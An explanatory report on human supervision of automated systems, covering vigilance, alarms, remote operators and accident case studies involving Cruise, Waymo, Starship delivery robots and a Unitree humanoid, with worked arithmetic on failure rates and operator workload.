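Suppose a hospital replaces its linen carts with ones that fail dangerously a tenth as often. The dispatcher used to miss 10% of failures, but now misses 40% because so little happens on her screen.

| | Old carts | New carts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per 10,000 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Share the dispatcher misses | 10% | 40% |
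| Injuries per 10,000 hours | 10 | 4 |
| Failures she catches | 90 | 6 |
| Hours of watching per failure caught | 111 | 1,667 |

The carts are ten times as reliable, but injuries fall only by a factor of 2.5. An engineer who assumed that the dispatcher would still miss 10% would have predicted one injury per 10,000 hours instead of four.

The new carts are still safer. They would be more dangerous than the old ones only if the dispatcher's share of missed failures rose more than tenfold, which is possible only if she missed less than 10% before. If she had missed 30% of failures with the old carts, they would have caused 30 injuries, while the new ones would cause only 10 even if she missed every failure. So better automation usually reduces harm by less than expected, and it increases harm only if the supervisor used to miss very few failures.

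The last row of the table shows that she used to prevent an injury about every 111 hours, or roughly every three weeks of full-time work, and now does so about once a year. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a person.

Adding an independent limit on the cart's movement, such as a bumper, multiplies the injury rate by the chance that the limit fails. If the bumper fails to prevent injury in 2% of the failures that the dispatcher misses, injuries with the new carts fall from 4 to 0.08 per 10,000 hours. The dispatcher might watch less carefully because of the bumper, but even if she stopped watching altogether, the rate would be only 0.2, a twentieth of the rate when she watches carts without bumpers. This assumes that the bumper doesn't fail for the same reasons as the cart.

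The model treats all failures as equally easy to notice, although a robot that stops is easier to notice than one that keeps driving in the wrong direction. It also leaves out failures that the dispatcher prevents, for instance by keeping carts out of a crowded ward. Its figures for missed failures are assumptions, since none of the experiments above measured how often people miss failures in a machine that fails once in a thousand hours.

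### Ways to help the supervisor

Varying the work is the most direct of several changes to the job that should reduce the share of missed failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found better detection when the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes. Deliberately making a hospital cart less reliable isn't a realistic option, though, and Bainbridge warns that adding artificial computer failures would make operators distrust the system. She suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A dispatcher could drive one cart remotely for 20 minutes a day, which would maintain her skill and break up the monitoring.

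Sensors can also monitor the supervisor. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) examined people's eye movements during a supervisory task and distinguished between disengagement and reduced vigilance. The distinction is useful because a camera that only checks gaze direction won't detect a supervisor who is looking at the screen but thinking about something else.

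Better alerts are another option, since a person who responds to alerts doesn't have to watch continuously. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a physical robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, while also checking the labels it had given to objects in its camera images. After each alert, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, placed points on a map for it to follow. These tasks resemble real supervision more closely than watching one screen does.

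However, alerts become harder to design as robots become more reliable. Suppose an alert catches 95% of dangerous failures and gives one false alarm every ten hours. Over 10,000 hours, the dispatcher gets 1,000 false alarms. With the old carts she also gets 95 real alerts, so about one alert in 12 is real. With the new carts she gets nine or ten real alerts, or about one in 106. She may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. Bainbridge adds that somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working.

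The remaining proposal is to ask for approval only when an action could have serious consequences. If a cart makes 300 moves in a shift and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, the porter needs 100 minutes to check them all, and he will soon start approving them without looking. If only ten moves need approval, such as entering an intensive care ward or using a lift that carries patients, he needs less than four minutes and can pay attention to each one.

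Requiring approval only for consequential moves is probably the best use of human approval, but somebody has to decide in advance which moves are consequential. Driving along an empty corridor would not be on the list, and the cart's scanner detects nothing in the corridor where the patient has fallen. Selective approval can therefore protect people from risks that the designers foresaw, but it does little about unexpected functional insufficiencies.

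### From simulators to physical robots

Most of this evidence comes from people, often students, at computers or in driving simulators. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. On this view, a result about boxes on a screen is of little use for predicting performance in a nuclear control room. Supervising a linen cart in one corridor is much more like a laboratory task than supervising a fleet of robotaxis is, so the objection is weaker for the cart.

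A related criticism, from Hancock, is that experimenters cause the decline in vigilance by forcing people to keep an artificial watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, reports this argument and responds that drivers in realistic studies of automated driving also get worse at detecting critical events over time, and that researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies finding about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

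Takeover times also differ between simulators and roads. The 2025 review of takeovers cites 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, whose drivers took between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds on average, much less than the slowest simulator results. But the manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road as part of their job, while many simulator participants were deliberately distracted, so the shorter times don't show that an ordinary driver using a phone would react as quickly.

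Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory than in real work. Kaber and Endsley's students faced three in ten minutes, or 18 an hour. The new carts in the example fail dangerously once in a thousand hours, which is 18,000 times less often. Participants also know that researchers are studying them and that something will probably happen. For both reasons, experiments may well overestimate how alert supervisors are during ordinary work. Real danger might make people more careful than they are in a simulator, but that danger is hard to feel after a year without an incident.

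The Spot study removes some of these doubts because it used a physical robot outdoors. Before the participants arrived, the researchers ran the robot without help to find out where it failed. Its problems included narrow passages, obstacles, and getting stuck or going back and forth. Supervisors tend to notice when a robot stops making progress, so even if they corrected these failures, a hospital could not infer whether a dispatcher would save a patient on the floor.

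The hospital could measure this by placing a dummy in the corridor at unannounced times and recording whether the dispatcher stops the cart before an independent device does. If she missed 8 of 20 dummies, her estimated miss rate would be 40%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Her miss rate would probably be higher on days without dummies, because she would soon learn to look out for them.

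## The Cruise robotaxi that moved off with a pedestrian under it

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has to respond to a crash on its own. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, in a manoeuvre its designers had included for safety. She survived, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

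A human driver caused the first impact. The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her forward on its bonnet and roof and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. Its driver later fled. Smith worries in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become an incomplete shorthand for what happened.

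Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the accident and published the analysis with many paragraphs and figures blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Smith criticises these redactions, which make some of Exponent's conclusions hard to check.

### The last three seconds before impact

The robotaxi had correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan indicated that they might collide. But when the software planned the robotaxi's own route, it checked only whether either of them was heading into its lane and did not account for where she might go if the Nissan hit her.

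The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to brake by that moment to avoid hitting her. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Judging by Exponent's published figures, a car programmed to brake whenever someone is hit in the next lane would probably have stopped in time. The robotaxi had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last chance to brake. A human driver typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer needs much less. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, though it lists the failure to anticipate her path as a contributing factor.

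### How three errors selected the manoeuvre

First, the software lost track of her position, detecting her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Just before the robotaxi hit her, most of her body was hidden from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

The software's changing classification of the pedestrian did not matter here, unlike Herzberg's in Tempe, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a person. It therefore chose the response for hitting a person but misjudged where she was.

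That led directly to the second error. When the car's collision detection system registers an impact, it uses the object's last tracked position to classify the impact as front, rear or side. The track wrongly placed the woman beside the car, so the system recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal impact and, instead of an emergency stop, triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

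The third error was in the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane and should have had nowhere to go, but because of the mislabelling, the software calculated that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

By then the left front wheel had run over her. The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph.

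Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The car would have stayed where it was if the software had recorded a frontal impact, whatever the map showed, and it probably would have stayed even with a side impact recorded if the map had been right.

The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. After about four seconds of dragging, the software wrongly classified this mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

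Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Apart from the wrong map label, an ordinary data error, this was another functional insufficiency.

### What a fallback needs to know

Cruise's cars also had fallbacks for malfunctions, and these depended on what the car could still do. A car with a minor fault finished its trip, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that lost its main driving system altogether stopped quickly in its lane. Self-tests can show much of what a car can still do.

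According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on factors including who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over to get out of traffic. That makes sense after a minor collision with another car, because a vehicle stopped in a busy lane can cause a second crash.

But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The software's model of the scene is risky to rely on right after a collision, because an error in that model may have caused the collision. Cruise's system estimated the woman's position using the same tracking that had just lost her.

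Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. An equivalent rule for a robotaxi would be to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person until the car, or someone helping it, has established where that person is. Cruise's car instead assumed a wrong position for the pedestrian and moved off. A runtime monitor could enforce the rule, because it would only have to block the motors after an impact, not find the person.

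If the car had stayed stopped, it would not have dragged the woman, but she would still have been in danger, pinned under it when rescuers arrived.

The car halted for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for a safety operator in the driver's seat to react. But an operator who felt the bump would have had about seven seconds to brake while the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona were too late to help. According to the company's interview notes, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

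### The recall and the suspended permits

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the driving software in November 2023. It said that with the updated version, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had played or tried to play a full video for officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that they meant to mislead regulators. Smith concludes, however, that Cruise at some point began intentionally misleading the public in what it told the press.

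Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive left. In January 2024 Cruise said that five state and federal agencies, including the US Department of Justice, had open investigations or inquiries.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Before the recall, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

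Quinn Emanuel's report describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in "over five million miles of total driving". Some of those miles may have been driven with a safety operator on board.

If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

P(none) = e^(−m/M)

where m is the distance driven and M is the average distance between events. The table applies this to 5 million miles. The last column gives the distance a fleet must drive to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, which is about three times M.

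| Average distance between events | Events expected in 5 million miles | Chance of seeing none | Distance for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 50 | Practically zero | 300,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | 5 | 0.7% | 3 million miles |
| 10 million miles | 0.5 | 61% | 30 million miles |
| 100 million miles | 0.05 | 95% | 300 million miles |

On Cruise's estimate, the company had a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without seeing this failure. A clean record over that distance would have been good evidence that the cars had no problems that occur every 100,000 miles, but almost no evidence about whether they had this one.

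A single accident isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. One accident in 5 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, and Cruise's whole range falls within those limits.

Gathering evidence by driving more miles is slow. If all 950 cars had each covered 100 miles a day, an illustrative figure, they would have needed almost a year to reach 30 million miles and more than eight years to reach 300 million. Engineers would have changed the software many times by then, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

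Rare problems also become regular as a fleet grows. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports more than 100 million fully autonomous miles in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Over that distance, a flaw like Cruise's would be expected to cause one to ten such collisions.

A test track can reveal some of these problems much faster. The rate of this failure is how often a person ends up on the ground in front of the car, multiplied by how often the car then pulls over when it should stay put. The first number may be tiny, but engineers can measure the second with a dummy. If the car made the wrong choice half the time, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten of ten independent trials.

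Engineers can only run a test that someone has thought of. Simulation has the same limitation, since they simulate situations they have imagined or already recorded. Road driving can reveal a combination that nobody imagined, such as a hit-and-run in the next lane beside a mislabelled kerb, but in this case it did so only after a person was hurt.

### When hundreds of cars stop in place

The Cruise accident may seem like a reason to have robotaxis stop where they are whenever their software is uncertain. Waymo's cars did much the same on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

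The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still, and Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

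At a city hearing in March 2026, a supervisor cited Waymo data showing 1,593 stoppages. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once, and that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

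A single robotaxi waiting at a junction for half a minute is a nuisance, but the power cut gave hundreds of them the same problem at once and put them all in the same queue for help. The safety of stopping depends partly on how many other cars are also stopping, so a designer who assesses a fallback one car at a time will miss this risk. Stanford CIS points out that if the outage had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance.

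In a regional outage, Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without first contacting remote staff, a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should keep junctions clearer, but people will check fewer crossings. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote staff used to catch mistakes, a figure that Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include.

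None of this is an argument against a rule that cars stay stopped after hitting a person. Collisions are much rarer than dark signals during a power cut, so cars following that narrower rule would seldom block a street. When they did, an ambulance might need to stop there anyway.

### Stopping first and moving later

Events followed the same order when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from between two queued vehicles. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

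The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Like Cruise's car, it pulled over, but only after a person had become involved.

This case was easier than the one in San Francisco because the girl got up and walked away, so nobody had to work out whether she was under the car. The collision therefore doesn't show what Waymo's software would have done if she had been. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened its own investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which lists the car's response after the impact among the matters to examine.

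Waymo says, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The car hit her at 6 mph, with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph, so its quick braking probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison covers only what happened after she appeared. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children were arriving at school and a queue of vehicles hid the kerb. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough in those conditions.

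The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). By these figures, if the car had still been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of her, though the speeds are approximate and the margin is small.

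## Delivery robots on pavements and their remote operators

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot caused an accident that hurt up to nine people in Tallinn, Estonia, apparently without touching any of them. A collision with a delivery robot should do little damage, because these robots are much smaller and slower than robotaxis.

The robot came from Starship Technologies, an Estonian company whose six-wheeled machines carry up to 15 kilograms of food or parcels along the pavement. At about 6 p.m., in the dark, it drove onto a pedestrian crossing on a red light, according to *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot and threw it across the road. The figure of nine comes from TLT, the city's bus company.

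### Two accounts of the getaway

Andrei Novikov, a member of TLT's management board, told ERR that the robot had, so to speak, "fled", because it drove off after the collision. A TLT spokesperson added that leaving the scene without fulfilling one's legal duties may be an offence.

Starship disputes this. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, says the robot contacted an office team whose task was to move it off the road, then waited at the kerb. He says it stayed at the scene for about 10 minutes. In El Cronista's version of his account, the robot waited 10 minutes before it contacted the team, which would be worse because it might have stood in the road all that time. In either version, a robot driving from the road to the kerb could look as if it was escaping. Its location log should show how long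 it stayed.

The bus left too, after the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody said yes. He and TLT's control centre decided to continue the route because the damage was slight and a stationary bus could have blocked rush-hour traffic. Aaviksoo says Starship considered the situation clear because the bus had gone and no police or rescue vehicles were in view.

Estonian rules require a robot's operator to make sure that the robot stops after an accident and endangers nobody else. The operator must also alert the emergency services if it can tell, for example through a camera, that someone is hurt. But a camera on a pavement robot is unlikely to show people who have fallen inside a bus, so Starship's team may not have known that anyone was injured.

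### Why it crossed on red

According to El Cronista, Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. He said the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart, and that its light sensor did not work properly. He added that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

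The sensor problem sounds like an ordinary fault, which a self-test might have found. The billboard and the lined-up signals look more like triggering conditions for a functional insufficiency, since they could mislead a robot with no faults. This account is preliminary and comes from the company responsible for the robot, which had not finished its internal investigation.

The part about approaching vehicles is hard to reconcile with the bus. A robot in Estonia must check that a road is safe to cross and must give way, so its check for traffic should have caught the mistake about the signal. Two independent checks that each fail once in 1,000 crossings would fail together once in a million. But darkness can weaken both checks, in which case they are not independent, and if the software treated an apparently empty road as evidence that the light was green, the robot had only one check.

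*Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that Starship has rerouted its deliveries around the crossing while the accident is investigated. This protects people whatever the cause turns out to be, but only at that crossing.

### Harm through other people's reactions

The energy that hurt people in Tallinn came from the bus, so limiting the robot's mass and speed could not have reduced it. A loaded robot might weigh 40 kilograms and move at 1.5 metres per second, which gives it 45 joules of kinetic energy. A 70-kilogram passenger on a bus travelling at 30 kilometres per hour has about 2,400 joules. If the bus slows by 4 metres per second in one second, a passenger who isn't holding on moves forward at 4 metres per second relative to the seats and rails, about as fast as someone who has fallen 0.8 metres.

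A robot a tenth of the weight might have caused the same injuries if the driver had seen it and braked. Novikov said he did not know whether the driver could tell at once if the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. A driver who knew it was a robot carrying groceries might reasonably have braked less and hit it. In the dark, the driver had to allow for the possibility that it was a person. Novikov thinks the driver was right to brake, but that a harder stop would have had much worse consequences.

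A lower speed limit for the robot could have increased the risk. Crossing a nine-metre road takes 6 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 12 seconds at half that speed, so a slower robot spends twice as long in the road, where a driver may have to react to it.

Making the robot visible from further away would help more. To stop from 30 kilometres per hour within 10 metres, a bus must brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared. Within 40 metres, it needs only 0.9, which most standing passengers could cope with. The best protection is to keep the robot off the road when it is not allowed there.

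Injury records can easily miss this kind of harm, as they can when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. In Tallinn, a passenger can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the robot's owner. Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that the agency's accident database contained no delivery-robot accidents with casualties, but that some incidents may never have been reported to the police.

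### What 4,000 safe crossings prove

Aaviksoo calls such accidents rare. According to Rhein-Zeitung (2026), he said that Starship's robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries and covered 24 million kilometres in seven countries, and had passed this crossing successfully more than 4,000 times.

That is good evidence that the robots don't often cause serious accidents. Whether they make deliveries safer also depends on how many injuries couriers in cars and on mopeds would have caused over the same 11 million trips.

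The record is much weaker evidence about this failure. Most of the 24 million kilometres were presumably on pavements, where a robot doesn't need to read traffic lights. By the arithmetic used for Cruise, one failure in about 4,000 passes at the crossing is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 700 to one in 160,000. Even that range assumes that all the passes were alike, but many must have been in daylight, and the light sensor may have failed only recently, so the robots may have made very few passes in the conditions of that evening.

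If a crossing counts as successful whenever the robot reaches the other side without a collision, the successes would include any robot that crossed an empty road on red. Starship could find out how often its robots misread the signal by comparing their recordings with the timing of the lights.

Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Starship expanded to 67 campuses but announced in May that it was shifting its US business towards grocery deliveries. If that puts more robots on city streets, their record on campus paths will be a poorer guide to their safety.

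### The parking attendant in Tempe

On 22 September 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant working at Arizona State University in Tempe. In an Arizona lawsuit, she alleges that the fall fractured her spine, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Her lawyers say the injuries have left her with a lifelong impairment.

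The campus police had video of the incident. *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023) reports that the robot first stopped abruptly on the pavement and backed up as a car tried to enter the garage. It later set off again, and Perez crossed behind it. The robot suddenly reversed into her and kept reversing as she fell. It then moved forward a few feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. According to the police video analyst, it stopped without hitting her a second time.

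Van Buhler, the officer who attended, recorded a four-inch cut on her arm, lower back pain and difficulty walking. His report supports her account of the collision, but it cannot confirm the fracture, which she says doctors diagnosed later.

Accounts differ on why the robot reversed into Perez. The AI Incident Database's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024), a copy of a news report, quotes Starship saying the contact happened "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle". Van Buhler saw no car trying to enter and nothing else in front of the robot when it reversed. Both could be right if the software detected a vehicle that wasn't there.

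In its answer to the lawsuit, Starship argues that Perez's own negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party caused her injuries (Carey, 2026, *Can You Believe It?*). No court has decided the case. Mehr News Agency's *روبات حمل مرسوله یک پیرزن را به زمین انداخت*, an Iranian report citing the Independent, says a jury will hear it in early 2027.

If Starship's account is correct, the robot reversed as a fallback action, with the same weakness as the Cruise car's move to the side of the road. Backing away from a car is safe only if nobody is behind the robot.

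A very low speed would not rule out a serious injury either. A 40-kilogram robot moving at half a metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy, while a 65-kilogram person whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall releases about 510 joules. A push could therefore stay within the contact limits for factory robots and still make an elderly person fall. A rear sensor that blocked reversing whenever something was close behind would address this risk more directly than a low speed would. A bumper that cut the motors at the first touch would at least have stopped the robot from pushing as she fell.

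Arizona law also requires a delivery company to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). The complaint therefore also names an unidentified remote operator, alleging that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into Perez.

### What a remote operator can do

Remote help comes in two main forms, remote assistance and remote driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) defines both using SAE's terms for road vehicles. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The helper might click a series of points to mark a path, but the vehicle still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, a person steers,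 brakes and accelerates in real time.

Starship appears to use both. Aaviksoo says the robots generally move autonomously, but in some situations they connect to the office team, which takes over control if necessary. A robot may also wait for help. The news report in the AI Incident Database describes robots at a university in North Carolina that regularly got stuck at traffic lights for up to 15 minutes, apparently until someone could help them cross.

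A remote operator depends on the robot's sensors to see the street, and the view is slightly delayed. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 2.25 metres in those 1.5 seconds, before it starts to brake. A car approaching at 50 kilometres per hour gets about 21 metres closer in the same time.

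With these delays, even an attentive operator probably could not have pressed stop in time to prevent the collision with Perez. If she was half a metre behind the robot and it reversed at half a metre per second, it would have reached her in one second. The operator would have had a better chance of preventing the second reversal, because Perez was already on the ground. If the operator was steering, as the complaint alleges in the alternative, avoiding the collision depended on whether the camera view showed what was behind the robot.

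The connection can also fail altogether. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that asks for help at a construction site it cannot drive through on its own. If the connection fails halfway through, the helper can't control the vehicle, which is now in a place its software was not designed for. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line can be unsafe on a city road when another vehicle is following.

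Companies mostly choose where to allow remote operation based on network quality, but nobody can guarantee that a wireless connection will hold. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing it only where a system designed for the purpose can bring the vehicle to a low-risk stop without remote help.

Standing still is usually adequate for a delivery robot on the pavement, though the robot may block someone in a wheelchair. On a crossing, standing still leaves the robot in front of traffic. A robot that followed this principle would enter the road only if it could get off without help.

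### How many robots one person can serve

Aaviksoo told ERR News that people do not monitor the robots constantly, because there are several thousand around the world and watching them all would be physically impossible and economically unsustainable. Instead, one helper serves many robots, and each robot sends a request only when it needs help.

Let T be the average time a robot runs unaided and t the average time a helper spends on each call. Each robot then goes through a cycle of length T + t and occupies the helper for t of it. The helper has no time left when the robots' shares add up to the whole cycle, so the largest number of robots is

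N = (T + t)/t

In a hypothetical case where a robot runs for 30 minutes between calls for help and each call takes 2 minutes, one helper can serve (30 + 2)/2 = 16 robots. Van Buhler learned that 19 robots were out in Tempe that morning, which would be too many for one person at those rates.

The formula works only if the robots' calls never overlap. When two robots call at the same moment, one waits 2 minutes. The next table uses a standard queueing model with the same averages as before, but calls arrive at random and vary in length.

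| Robots per helper | Share of time the helper is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 25 seconds |
| 8 | 48% | 1 minute 17 seconds |
| 16 | 86% | 5 minutes 25 seconds |

A robot stuck on a crossing can't safely wait five minutes for help, though on a pavement the same wait only means cold food. A company can reduce the danger by answering calls from robots in the road first and by having several operators share the calls. Neither measure is enough if many robots need help at once for the same reason. If heavy snow stopped all 16 robots, the last would wait half an hour. Waymo's cars had the same problem on a larger scale during the power cut.

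Companies have a strong incentive to make robots call for help less often. If the robots ran for 300 minutes between calls instead of 30, one helper could in theory serve 151 of them, and a fleet of 3,000 would need about 20 helpers on duty instead of 188. It would then be hard to say that any helper was actively monitoring a robot, as Arizona law requires. Aaviksoo was talking about the worldwide fleet in 2026, so his remark is not evidence that Starship broke that law in 2023.

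### Mistakes that never lead to a call

The formula counts a robot's calls for help, so it leaves out mistakes the robot doesn't detect. If a robot misreads a red light as green, its software detects no problem that would trigger a call. In Aaviksoo's account, the robot in Tallinn contacted the office only after the bus had hit it.

People at the company may not suspect a mistake either. In April 2020, another delivery robot in Tallinn waited at the kerb while a bus turned the corner, then drove into the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees that a representative of the robot's owner at first said this was impossible, and that the representative accepted the robot had hit the bus only after watching the camera footage.

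Suppose a fleet's software misreads 100 traffic signals in a year and flags 90 of them as doubtful. Remote operators correct those 90, and the other 10 send a robot onto the road at the wrong time. Doubling the number of operators would shorten the queue but would not prevent those 10 errors. If an update makes the software overconfident, so that it flags only 50 of the 100, operators get fewer calls and the company can assign more robots to each of them, but the number of wrong crossings rises from 10 to 50. A low call rate can therefore mean either that the software makes few errors or that it fails to flag them. To tell which, the company has to check a sample of the crossings its robots made without calling an operator.

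It could also make the robots call for help even when the software's uncertainty is low. If that halved the time between calls to 15 minutes, one helper could serve 8 robots instead of 16. But this works only if the software registers some uncertainty, which it may not do for a billboard.

A robot could also call a helper at fixed places, whether or not it is uncertain. If a helper had spent 30 seconds checking the signal on each of the 4,000 passes at the Tallinn crossing, the checks would have taken about 33 hours. That is practical for one awkward junction, but probably not for every road a robot crosses. The helper would see the same billboard through the same camera, but would probably recognise it as a billboard. After several hundred correct readings, however, the helper might start approving crossings without looking, as the experiments on supervision suggest. If the traffic light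 transmitted its state by radio, the robot could wait on red whatever its camera detected and whether or not anyone was watching.

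## Humanoid robots at public shows

A humanoid robot's motors must keep correcting its balance, so it falls over if it loses power, whereas a delivery robot stays where it is. Many of the humanoids that the public meets are performing. Unitree Robotics, a manufacturer in Hangzhou, became famous in China when its robots danced on the national New Year television gala, and other companies now rent out its robots for dance and martial-arts shows. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026.

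Several of these robots have hit spectators or handlers. Most of the evidence is short phone videos, which show the blow but rarely who was controlling the robot.

### The kick in Xiangyang

In the best-documented case, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face on 12 November 2025 during her kindergarten class's visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Ziniu News (紫牛新闻), gives the account of her mother, who watched the security footage several times. A staff member steered the robot towards the children, and it took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. The girl had not moved. She needed stitches in her lip and lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment.

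A museum official said that the operator "misoperated" the robot after misjudging the safe distance. The operator worked for Anda, the company that runs the museum's exhibits. Anda confirmed that Unitree made the robot, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊).

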